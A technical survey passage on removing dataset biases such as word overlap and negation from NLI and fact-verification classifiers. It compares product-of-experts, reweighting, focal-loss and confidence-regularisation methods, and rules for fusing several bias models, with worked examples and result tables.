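# Removing several dataset biases at once when the biases of the test data are unknown

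## Bias features and how debiasing with a bias model works

Debiasing a classifier means training it so that it does not rely on patterns that predict the right label in the training data and stop predicting it elsewhere. Much of the research on this uses natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it leaves the matter open. Take the premise "The senator who did not vote did thank the judge" and three possible hypotheses:

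- "The senator did not vote." (entailment)
- "The judge did not vote." (neutral)
- "The senator did not thank the judge." (contradiction)

Every word of each hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and every hypothesis contains "not". Neither fact helps to tell the three cases apart, which requires working out who did what. In the usual training data, though, complete word overlap is a good clue to entailment, and a negation word in the hypothesis is a good clue to contradiction. A classifier that relies on overlap gets only the first hypothesis right, and one that relies on negation gets only the third.

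The clues come from the way people made the data. MNLI, the training set in most of the experiments below, contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They could quickly write a contradiction by negating the premise, or an entailment by dropping some of its words. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier using only the hypotheses. It labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, against about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

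For overlap, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 MNLI training examples in which all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and the label is entailment, and only 261 with the same overlap and another label. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule that overlap means entailment, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model can fit those 133 by adding a superficial rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

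### Definitions

A *bias feature*, often called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature", predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it in other data. A *core feature* has the same relation to the label in every distribution of interest. In this task, the core feature is how the meanings of the two sentences relate. Test data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if they come from one where features relate to labels differently.

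*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) formalizes this. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, and split the input $x$ into a biased part $b(x)$ and a remainder $g(x)$, which are independent given the label $y$. The relation between $g(x)$ and $y$ is the same under $P$ and $Q$. The biased part may be equally frequent under both, $P(b(x)) = Q(b(x))$, but its relation to the label differs, $P(y \mid b(x)) \neq Q(y \mid b(x))$. On this definition, debiasing should remove the learned link between the word "not" and one label but keep the word in the input, because the classifier needs its meaning.

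A *challenge set* for a bias feature consists of test examples on which that feature points to the wrong label. The second and third hypotheses above would belong in a challenge set for overlap, and the first and second would belong in one for negation.

### The test sets and what each one attacks

HANS, a dataset by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It has 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs, and in every one the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs but not in the other half ("The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor"), so strictly only the second half is a challenge set. Scoring merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI,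 including BERT, the pretrained language model that most of the work in this section fine-tunes. All four labelled the entailment half almost perfectly but scored below 10% in most of the non-entailment cases.

Hypothesis-only clues such as negation need another test. Gururangan and colleagues built a separate "hard" subset from the MNLI test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

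Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a fact verification dataset, by having annotators write 185,445 claims. The annotators extracted statements from Wikipedia and altered them, with negation as one of the permitted alterations. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The bias feature is the wording of the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refuted". They also found that a BERT model given the claims without any evidence reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

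FEVER-Symmetric is an evaluation set of 956 claim-evidence pairs. Each original pair is matched with a new claim and new evidence that have the same relation to each other but state the contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more pairs with the opposite label. Every claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording alone doesn't help predict the label. A leading FEVER system scored 81.8% on the original data but 58.7% on the symmetric set.

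### Correcting for one bias feature

Removing bias by deleting the training examples that a bias feature solves works badly. When He and colleagues removed every MNLI example that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and trained BERT on the rest, in-distribution accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 65.5%. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deletion can also create a new bias feature. If all contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. More recently, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reported results for ordinary training on MNLI without the examples that pair high overlap with entailment or negation with contradiction. Accuracy on HANS was 54.3%, barely above chance.

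The method that became standard keeps all the examples and changes what the classifier learns from each. The version described here comes from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019).

1. Train a *bias model*, an auxiliary model that predicts the label from one bias feature. For overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier on five measures of how far the two sentences share words. For FEVER, a model that reads only the claim will do. Then freeze it.
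2. Train the *main model*, the classifier one actually wants, on the full input. For each training example, combine its output with that of the bias model and compute the loss on the combination. This step is *fusion*. Only the main model's parameters change.
3. Discard the bias model, and use the main model alone at test time.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) merges the first two steps by training the bias model and the main model together. The bias model's own loss does not update any parameters the two models share.

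### The product of experts and its gradient

The commonest form of fusion is the *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' class probabilities and renormalises them. If the main model gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the bias model gives it $b_k$, the fused probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Write $x^b$ for the part of the input that the bias model uses and $x^{-b}$ for everything else. If the two are independent given the label $c$, then

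$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

The three labels are about equally common in MNLI, so $p(c)$ is nearly constant and can be ignored. The bias model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, and the main model learns the remaining factor, $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, which is the prediction from everything except the bias feature.

The gradient shows how this happens example by example. The loss on an example with true label $y$ is $L = -\log \hat p_y$. Let $z_k$ be the main model's raw score for class $k$, so that $p_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$. Then $\hat p_k$ is proportional to $b_k e^{z_k}$, and

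$$L = -z_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_j b_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y].$$

The gradient in ordinary training is the same expression with $p_k$ in place of $\hat p_k$. When the bias model gives the true label a probability close to 1, $\hat p_y$ is also close to 1 unless $p_y$ is near zero. Every component of the gradient is then close to 0, and the example changes the main model very little. When the bias model has no information about the label, it gives every label the same probability, so $\hat p_k$ equals $p_k$ and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

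The bias model also affects the average gradient over examples. Suppose 80% of the hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the fused prediction is already right on average. The gradients from these examples then sum to zero, so they don't train the main model to link "not" with contradiction.

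This all relies on the independence assumption, which Clark and colleagues deliberately violated. They added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually matched the label, and a second token that marked when the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first. On examples where the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias model's contribution and gave the class that the token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give about 33%. The product can therefore overcorrect. Their learned-mixin variant multiplies $\log b_k$ by a weight that the main model computes for each input, and it raised this average to 34.5%.

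### Reweighting, focal loss and confidence regularisation

Three other methods use the same bias model without multiplying probabilities. *Example reweighting*, which Clark and colleagues ran as a baseline, scales the ordinary loss by the bias model's error:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\,\log p_y.$$

Reweighting needs some examples that the bias model gets clearly wrong. Clark and colleagues tested it with a planted token that only ruled out one of the three labels. The bias model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost uniform. Reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% with no correction to 70.4%, while the product of experts reached 77.3%.

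*Debiased focal loss*, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, adds an exponent that sets how sharply the weight falls:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary training and with $\gamma = 1$ it is reweighting. Their default is $\gamma = 2$.

*Confidence regularisation* starts from a complaint about all of the above. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, argue that shrinking the gradient on biased examples amounts to throwing away training data, and that this is why in-distribution accuracy falls. Their method first trains a teacher, a copy of the main model with ordinary training, and takes its output probabilities $t_k$. It then flattens them according to how well the bias model did, and trains the main model to match the result:

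$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

The target approaches equal probabilities when the bias model is sure of the right label, and is the teacher's unchanged output when the bias model gives that label almost no probability. The main model still learns from every example, but with less confidence on the biased ones. This works poorly when most examples are biased. In Quora Question Pairs, a set of question pairs marked as duplicates or not, the overlap model gave the right answer with over 80% confidence on 53% of the examples, against 12% in MNLI. Most targets were nearly uniform, and in-distribution accuracy fell after all.

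### A worked example

The senator example can be worked through with a bias model whose only input is whether the hypothesis contains "not". For any hypothesis that does, it outputs 0.1 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 0.8 for contradiction. If the main model outputs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the same labels early in training, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.04, 0.03 and 0.24. Dividing these by their sum, 0.31, gives fused probabilities of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.77. For confidence regularisation, the example assumes that the teacher assigns 0.90 to the true label and 0.05 to each of the others.

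The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the main model's score for the true label (the negative of the gradient on that score).

| Method | "The senator did not thank the judge" (contradiction, bias model right) | "The senator did not vote" (entailment, bias model wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Product of experts | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Reweighting | 0.14 | 0.54 |
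| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Every correction reverses the order, so the example the bias model gets wrong now counts for more. Only the product of experts pushes harder on that example than ordinary training does. Unlike the others, confidence regularisation has a target of 0.47 for the first hypothesis, and once the main model's probability for contradiction passes that value, it pushes the probability back down.

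### Results against one known bias feature

These methods help on the test set for which the researchers chose the bias model. With an overlap bias model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 66.3% with the product of experts and to 69.3% with debiased focal loss. With a claim-only bias model, the product of experts raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%. Utama and colleagues got about 69% on HANS with both the product of experts and confidence regularisation, but only the product of experts reduced accuracy on the MNLI test set, by 1.6 points.

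The HANS averages somewhat overstate how well the methods work, since half of that set is easy for a biased model. In *UNMASK* (2026), product of experts raises BERT's overall accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, but accuracy on non-entailment pairs where the hypothesis is a contiguous part of the premise rises only from 1.4% to 15.3%. Reliance on superficial cues remains a concern with larger models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) asks why language models keep so much of their accuracy on MNLI when the text is corrupted, and considers superficial cues that survive the corruption a possible explanation.

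In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the bias feature in advance and tested on data built to expose it. Utama and colleagues trained one model against overlap and another against hypothesis-only clues, scored each only on its own challenge data, and left handling several biases at once to later work. But MNLI contains both features and others. One can combine several bias models, but a bias model for a feature that the test data lack can lower accuracy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* and noted that the bias features in the test data are usually unknown. He and colleagues had already observed that good performance on the shifted distribution is impossible without some outside knowledge of the bias. The problem is therefore to decide which of the training data's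 many bias features to correct for, and how strongly, without knowing which ones the test data contain.

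## Rules for fusing several bias models

A main model trained against one bias feature can still rely on another. The usual remedy is to train one bias model per feature and use all of them to guide the training of a single main model, which requires a rule for combining their outputs. Suppose there are $m$ bias models, and let $b^{(j)}_k$ be the probability that bias model $j$ assigns to class $k$. As before, $p_k$ is the main model's probability for class $k$ and $y$ is the true label.

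A single classifier trained on all the bias features would make a fusion rule unnecessary. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues decided against one because they did not want it to learn relations between the features. Keeping the bias models separate also has a drawback, described below.

### Four rules

The *joint product of experts* multiplies the probabilities of all the bias models with those of the main model:

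$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k \prod_{j} b^{(j)}_k}{\sum_i p_i \prod_{j} b^{(j)}_i}.$$

In code, this is a sum of log-probabilities, $\log p_k + \sum_j \log b^{(j)}_k$, followed by a softmax, which exponentiates the sums and rescales the results to add up to 1. The loss and its gradient have the same form as with one bias model.

The *product of example weights* extends reweighting. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, multiply the weights that the separate bias models would give to training example $i$, and divide by the total weight of the batch:

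$$w_i = \prod_{j} \left(1 - b^{(j)}_{y_i}\right), \qquad L = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,(-\log p_{y_i})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the weights within a batch matter.

The *averaged focal loss*, also from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, first averages the bias models and then puts the average into the debiased focal loss:

$$\bar b_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} b^{(j)}_k, \qquad L = -(1 - \bar b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

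They describe this as an average of predictions, but their formula averages the raw pre-softmax scores. This gives a renormalised geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the arithmetic mean shown here. The difference is usually small.

An *ensemble of separately debiased models* combines the predictions of several main models rather than combining the bias models. Liu and colleagues used reweighting to train one main model against each bias model, then combined the main models' predictions. This method needs $m$ main models at test time, while the other rules need one.

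*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) applies a softmax to the outputs of several auxiliary models to get one bias distribution, and only that distribution enters the product. A rule that scales each bias by its strength and then takes a minimum is described later, with the methods for weighting biases.

### One example under each rule

In the earlier example, the premise is "The senator who did not vote did thank the judge", the hypothesis is "The senator did not thank the judge", and the correct label is contradiction. Bias model A predicts from negation and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Bias model B predicts from word overlap and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At the start of training, the main model gives each label a probability of one third.

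The joint product multiplies the probabilities from A and B, which gives 0.08, 0.01 and 0.08. The main model's probabilities are equal, so they change nothing, and normalizing gives fused probabilities of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The upward push on the main model's score for contradiction is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. For the averaged focal loss, the mean probability of contradiction is 0.45, so the weight with $\gamma = 2$ is $0.55^2 = 0.30$ (0.33 if raw scores are averaged instead). The product of weights is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

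| Rule | A alone | B alone | A and B | A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint product of experts (push) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Averaged focal loss, γ = 2 (weight) | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Product of example weights (weight) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble of reweighted models (weight) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 in one model, 0.90 in the other | 0.20 in both |

The first row gives the push itself, and the other rows give factors that multiply the ordinary push of 0.67. Before the batch division, the push is therefore about 0.20 for the averaged focal loss and about 0.12 for the product of weights.

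The rules differ most when the bias models disagree. In the joint product, the predictions of A and B for entailment and contradiction nearly cancel, so much of the training signal remains. In the product of weights, a single bias model that gets the example right is enough to make the weight small. If A gave contradiction 0.98 and B gave entailment 0.98, with 0.01 for each remaining label, the joint product would leave a training signal of about 0.50. The product of weights would be 0.02, so the example would have almost no effect on training.

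The joint product also pushes down the scores of the two wrong labels by different amounts, 0.47 for entailment and only 0.06 for neutral, because B wrongly favours entailment and neither model favours neutral. The weighted losses push both scores down equally, because a weight does not depend on which wrong label a bias model favours.

### Counting one feature twice

The last column of the table shows the case where both bias models give A's output. Their product is 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64, which normalizes to a fused probability of 0.97 for contradiction. The push falls to 0.03, although the second bias model has added no information. The product of weights has the same problem, because two identical weights multiply to $(1 - b_y)^2$, which is the debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ for one bias model. The averaged focal loss gives the same result for two copies of A as for one.

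The damage goes beyond a lost training example. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, show what the main model converges to under the product if it can fit the training data perfectly. Its probabilities become proportional to the true label probabilities divided by those of the bias model. With several bias models, the divisor is their product:

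$$p^*_k \;\propto\; \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\prod_{j} b^{(j)}_k}.$$

Suppose that negation is the only informative feature of a group of hypotheses, of which 10% are entailments, 10% are neutral and 80% are contradictions. Dividing by A's probabilities once correctly gives the three labels equal probabilities. Dividing twice gives 0.47 for entailment, 0.47 for neutral and 0.06 for contradiction. The main model has then learned to treat "not" as evidence against contradiction, which is the opposite of the original bias.

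Two bias models are unlikely to be exact copies in practice, but they can easily duplicate each other in part. Liu and colleagues used three bias models for MNLI: one for word overlap, a hypothesis-only classifier with 60.4% accuracy, and a classifier with 41.3% accuracy that uses only the lengths of the two sentences. The hypothesis-only classifier takes the whole hypothesis as input and can pick up its length, so a product of the three may count hypothesis length twice. Liu and colleagues found that neither the joint product nor the product of weights handled all three biases well at once (see the next section).

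*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) introduced the product of experts as a way to model data with many simple probability distributions, whose product can be much sharper than any one of them. The method was designed for experts trained together, so that each could adjust to the others. Hinton wrote that if the experts are first trained separately, their distributions have to be raised to a fractional power before they are multiplied. In debiasing, the bias models are usually frozen, so only the main model can adjust. It has to compensate for any double counting, and in doing so it learns the reversed bias.

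Raising each of two bias models to the power 1/2 would solve the problem if they were exact copies, because their product would equal a single copy. If they captured unrelated features, the same exponent would halve the correction for each. A parallel result exists in the theory of opinion pooling, which studies how to merge several people's probabilities for the same events. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue for multiplying probabilities when each person has private information, and for taking a geometric average when everyone has the same information. When two people each arrive at a probability of 0.8, their combined probability should be higher than 0.8 if they reached it independently from different evidence, but not if they read the same report.

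Bias models for real features tend to fall in between, so neither a plain product nor a plain average is quite right. Averaging also lets an uninformative bias model dilute the others. Adding a model that gives every label a probability of one third does not change the joint product, but in the averaged focal loss it raises A's weight from 0.04 to 0.19 and makes the correction for negation much weaker.

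### The independence assumption

The exact condition for the joint product extends the one for a single bias model. Let $x^{(j)}$ be the $j$-th bias feature and $x^s$ the core feature. If all of them are independent of one another given the label $c$, then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c)\,p(x^s \mid c)\prod_{j} p(x^{(j)} \mid c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^s) \prod_{j} \frac{p(c \mid x^{(j)})}{p(c)}.$$

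The second step applies Bayes' rule to each factor. As with one bias model, the main model is left to learn $p(c \mid x^s)$, apart from the factors of $p(c)$.

Independence given the label still allows two features that both point to contradiction to occur together often. It only rules out a dependence between them among examples that share a label. MNLI probably violates this condition. A crowd worker who writes a contradiction by inserting "not" into the premise leaves the other words in place, so among contradictions, negation and high overlap should occur together more often than if they were independent.

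Some invented numbers show the effect. If A and B are accurate for their own features and the features are independent given the label, hypotheses with both negation and full overlap should be entailments and contradictions equally often. Suppose that 80% of them are actually contradictions and 10% have each of the other labels. Dividing by the product of A and B leaves the main model with 0.06 for entailment and 0.47 for each of the other labels. The main model has learned a new superficial rule, that overlap combined with "not" excludes entailment, because neither bias model covered the combination. A single classifier trained on both features could have covered it and avoided double counting. But it would need enough training examples of each combination, and these can be scarce when bias features usually indicate the same label.

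Bias models can also capture part of the core feature. He and colleagues point out that a model given only the words of the two sentences, without their order, still has some information about what the sentences could mean, so not all of its accuracy comes from bias. Their model of this kind reached 66.1% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 52.5% for a hypothesis-only model. Each bias model added to the product may therefore remove some useful signal.

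When the classes are not equally common, leaving out the factors of $p(c)$ causes a larger error with each added bias model, because the correct formula divides by $p(c)$ once per model. Consider a two-class task in which one class makes up 20% of the data, and an example whose core feature gives no evidence for either class. With one bias model, the main model gives both classes equal probability. With two, it favours the rare class by 4 to 1, and with three, by 16 to 1. For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave entailment and non-entailment examples equal total weight, which prevented their overlap model from learning how common each class was.

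Clark and colleagues' learned mixin learns the exponent, or weight, for each bias model during training. It worked well on their planted token, setting the weight to zero where the token was random and to 1.91 on average elsewhere. Accuracy on the shifted test set rose from 71.9% with the plain product to 75.8%. The method did much worse on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test set whose passages contain added misleading sentences. The average weight there was only 0.13, and the main model scored 42.3, no better than the 42.5 of ordinary training. An extra penalty that forced the bias model to have more influence raised the weight to 5.16 and the score to 51.8. But Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so the experiment doesn't show how to set it when the test data are unknown.

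### The calibration assumption

The formula also requires the bias models to be *calibrated*, which means that their probabilities match how often each label is correct. When a calibrated model gives a label a probability of 0.8, for instance, that label is correct 80% of the time. A bias model can predict labels as accurately as its feature permits and still be badly calibrated.

Xiong and colleagues proved two results for a single bias model and two equally common classes. The first applies to examples that receive the same probability from the bias model. Once the bias model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, the larger the error, the less often the debiased main model agrees with the label that the core feature makes more likely. The threshold is lower when the core feature leaves the label uncertain, which is common in natural language inference because people often disagree about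 the right label.

The second result is that, given the whole input, the debiased model predicts the less probable of the two labels exactly when the bias model overestimates the probability of the more probable one. An overconfident bias model therefore lowers accuracy on in-distribution test data too.

Double counting has the same effect as overconfidence. In a two-class task, two copies of a calibrated bias model that outputs 0.8 have a renormalised product of 0.94. If the true probability is 0.8, the main model will predict the wrong label on these examples. Preventing this would require calibrating the product, since each copy is already calibrated on its own.

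Xiong and colleagues tested calibration by adjusting each bias model's probabilities before training the main model. Their simpler method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one fitted number. The other, Dirichlet calibration, fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and reduced calibration error more. With the product of experts, Dirichlet calibration raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9% on FEVER-Symmetric and from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS. The HANS gain is less certain because the uncalibrated method had a standard deviation of 3.4 points there over five runs. Calibration made the learned mixin, which the theory does not cover, worse on HANS, and results for image classification were inconsistent.

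All of these experiments used one bias model at a time, but miscalibration would also affect joint fusion. Xiong and colleagues found that their overlap model for MNLI was overconfident and their hypothesis-only model underconfident. Multiplying the two without recalibrating them would correct too strongly for overlap and too weakly for hypothesis clues. The relative strength of the two corrections would then depend partly on calibration errors unrelated to how harmful each feature is.

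### Joint debiasing on MNLI

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested the joint product and the averaged focal loss on BERT with two bias models. One took only the hypothesis as input. The other used the similarity between the two sentences' BERT representations and overlap features based on the rules that HANS was built to expose, such as whether the hypothesis is a contiguous part of the premise. They used HANS to test for reliance on overlap and MNLI-hard, a hard subset of the MNLI development data, to test for reliance on hypothesis clues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

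| Bias models | Method | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis-only | Product of experts | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Hypothesis-only | Debiased focal loss | 84.85 | 78.92 | 60.63 |
| Overlap | Product of experts | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.30 | 77.66 | 69.26 |
| Both | Joint product | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.04 |
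| Both | Averaged focal loss | 84.49 | 78.36 | 69.10 |

Joint training largely keeps both gains. On MNLI-hard, both joint models score about 0.6 points below the corresponding hypothesis-only model, losing more than a third of a small gain. On HANS, the averaged focal loss model stays within 0.2 points of the overlap model, and the joint product model scores 1.7 points higher than its overlap counterpart. Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI data hardly changes. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected joint training to cause a slight loss, because the main model has to favour training examples that suit both corrections.

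Correcting for hypothesis clues alone lowered accuracy on HANS from 61.9% to 60.4% with the product and to 60.6% with the focal loss. This is only a weak first sign of conflict between bias features, because ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on HANS across four runs. The hypothesis-only model lowered HANS accuracy by 1.5 points on its own but raised it by 1.7 when combined with the overlap model, so one cannot predict the effect of a combination from single-bias experiments.

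The larger limitation is that each test set matches one of the two bias models. The experiment shows that one main model can improve on two challenge sets when the researchers know both sets in advance. It does not include a bias model for a feature that neither test set targets, so it cannot show how much an unnecessary correction hurts performance.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that the right strength of correction depends on the test data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, an older inference dataset with hypothesis clues similar to MNLI's, and tested it on twelve datasets containing different amounts of this bias. To account for these differences, they added a parameter to the product of experts that sets the strength of the bias model. For most datasets, they tuned it on development data from the dataset being tested. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%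 on the inference dataset SciTail, but fell from 74.4% to 73.6% on MNLI, whose biases resemble those of the training data. With several bias models, each would need its own strength, and there would be no development data for tuning them if the test distribution were unknown.

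## Experiments in which an added bias model lowers accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested what a correction does on data aimed at other bias features. They trained BERT on MNLI with their three bias models, for word overlap, hypothesis-only clues and sentence length, first one at a time and then together. They then scored every resulting main model on seven test sets:

- *SNLI-hard*: 3,200 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.
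- *Hypothesis patterns*: 370 MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains wording that usually goes with a different label.
- *HANS*.
- *Misleading words*: 650 examples on which a classifier that uses only single words and word pairs is badly misled.
- *Synonyms and antonyms*: 9,900 examples that depend on how two words are related in meaning.
- *Swapped sentences*: 9,800 MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged, scored only on whether they contradict each other.
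- *Length mismatch*: 9,800 MNLI pairs with filler such as "and true is true" added to change the sentence lengths.

### Three bias models and seven test sets

The table gives the uncorrected model's accuracy in percent and each corrected model's difference from it in percentage points, based on the median of three runs. In cells with two numbers, the first is for reweighting and the second is for the product of experts.

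| Test set | No correction (accuracy) | Overlap | Hypothesis-only | Length | Product of weights | Joint product | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | −1.3 / −0.8 | +0.4 / −0.4 | +0.4 / +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | −3.3 / −3.8 | +0.8 / −0.9 | +1.3 / −0.6 | −2.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| HANS | 63.8 | +5.4 / +7.2 | +1.9 / 0.0 | −6.9 / −4.3 | −9.2 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
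| Misleading words | 65.4 | −0.6 / −1.2 | +1.7 / +3.5 | −0.5 / +1.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | +1.4 / +2.2 | +0.4 / −0.6 | +0.1 / −0.1 | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 | −1.3 / +1.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | +0.1 / −0.5 | −0.6 / −1.1 | +0.4 / +0.5 | +0.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Ordinary MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 / −0.7 | +0.8 / −0.2 | −3.2 / −2.6 | +0.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

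The six models with a single correction score below the uncorrected model in 22 of 42 comparisons across the seven test sets. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, but the overlap correction shows a real trade-off. It raises accuracy on HANS by 5.4 to 7.2 points and lowers it on both test sets for hypothesis clues, by about 1 point on SNLI-hard and 3.3 to 3.8 points on hypothesis patterns. The hypothesis patterns set is the smaller of the two, and a loss of 3.8 points there amounts to 14 examples.

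The overlap correction also helps on the synonym and antonym examples, which other researchers built for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these examples pairs a premise with a copy in which a few words are changed, so the two sentences overlap heavily. A test set can therefore contain a bias feature that its makers did not have in mind.

The length correction has the worst trade-off in the table, gaining at most half a point on the length-mismatch set and losing 4.3 to 6.9 points on HANS and about 3 points on ordinary MNLI data. These losses are odd because the length classifier is right only 41.3% of the time. If it were calibrated, it would give its preferred label an average probability of about 0.41, so all training examples would have similar weights and reweighting would differ little from ordinary training. Perhaps the classifier was overconfident, or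 the length runs differed from the others in some way that Liu and colleagues do not mention.

With all three bias models, both joint training rules score lower on HANS than the uncorrected model. The joint product scores 61.5%, which is between its lowest and highest scores with a single bias model. The product of weights scores 54.6%, lower than reweighting with any one of the three. Across the seven test sets, the uncorrected model averages 75.1%, the joint product 74.6% and the product of weights 73.6%.

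Liu and colleagues did not try pairs of bias models, so the table does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the length model and how much from the fusion rules. The length model is the more likely cause, because accuracy on HANS rose when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the joint product with only overlap and hypothesis-only models.

### Does the ensemble solve the problem?

The ensemble of three separately reweighted models scores 72.5% on HANS and averages 77.0% over the seven test sets. It is the only corrected model that does not lose accuracy on four further inference datasets not designed as attacks (58.1% on average, against 58.0% without correction). It still scores slightly below the uncorrected model on misleading words, where the hypothesis-only correction alone gains 1.7 points or more.

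This ensemble runs three models at test time, and combining models often raises accuracy even without debiasing. Liu and colleagues did not report the obvious control, an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models. They did report a similar comparison for RoBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model, trained on four merged datasets. One such model scored 79.6% on HANS, an ensemble of three scored 77.5%, and an ensemble of three different architectures scored 80.1%. Plain ensembling therefore does not reliably help on HANS, so debiasing probably accounts for part of the 72.5%. The gains on swapped sentences and ordinary MNLI data, where the ensemble beats all three of its members, look more like the usual benefit of ensembling.

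Using a better pretrained model raised accuracy more than any of these corrections. RoBERTa-large with ordinary training on MNLI scored 80.0% on HANS. It also scored higher than every debiased BERT model on the five other test sets where they can be compared.

### Choosing the size of each bias model

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the bias models themselves were part of the difficulty. Earlier work mostly used one simple classifier for every bias feature. If the classifier is too weak, it misses part of the bias. If it is too powerful, it also learns some of the core feature. Their procedure treats each bias feature separately:

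1. Collect the training examples that have the feature, such as a negation word in the hypothesis, and train bias models of several sizes on them.
2. Fuse each bias model with a BERT-base main model, using the product of experts.
3. Score the main models on a held-out challenge set for the feature. Keep the bias model whose main model scores highest.

Zhao and colleagues used a BERT model that saw only the claim to identify biased examples in FEVER, because no feature as simple as a negation word marks them. The training examples this model classified correctly became the biased training set, and the held-out examples it misclassified became the challenge set. They repeated the procedure with a model that saw only the evidence.

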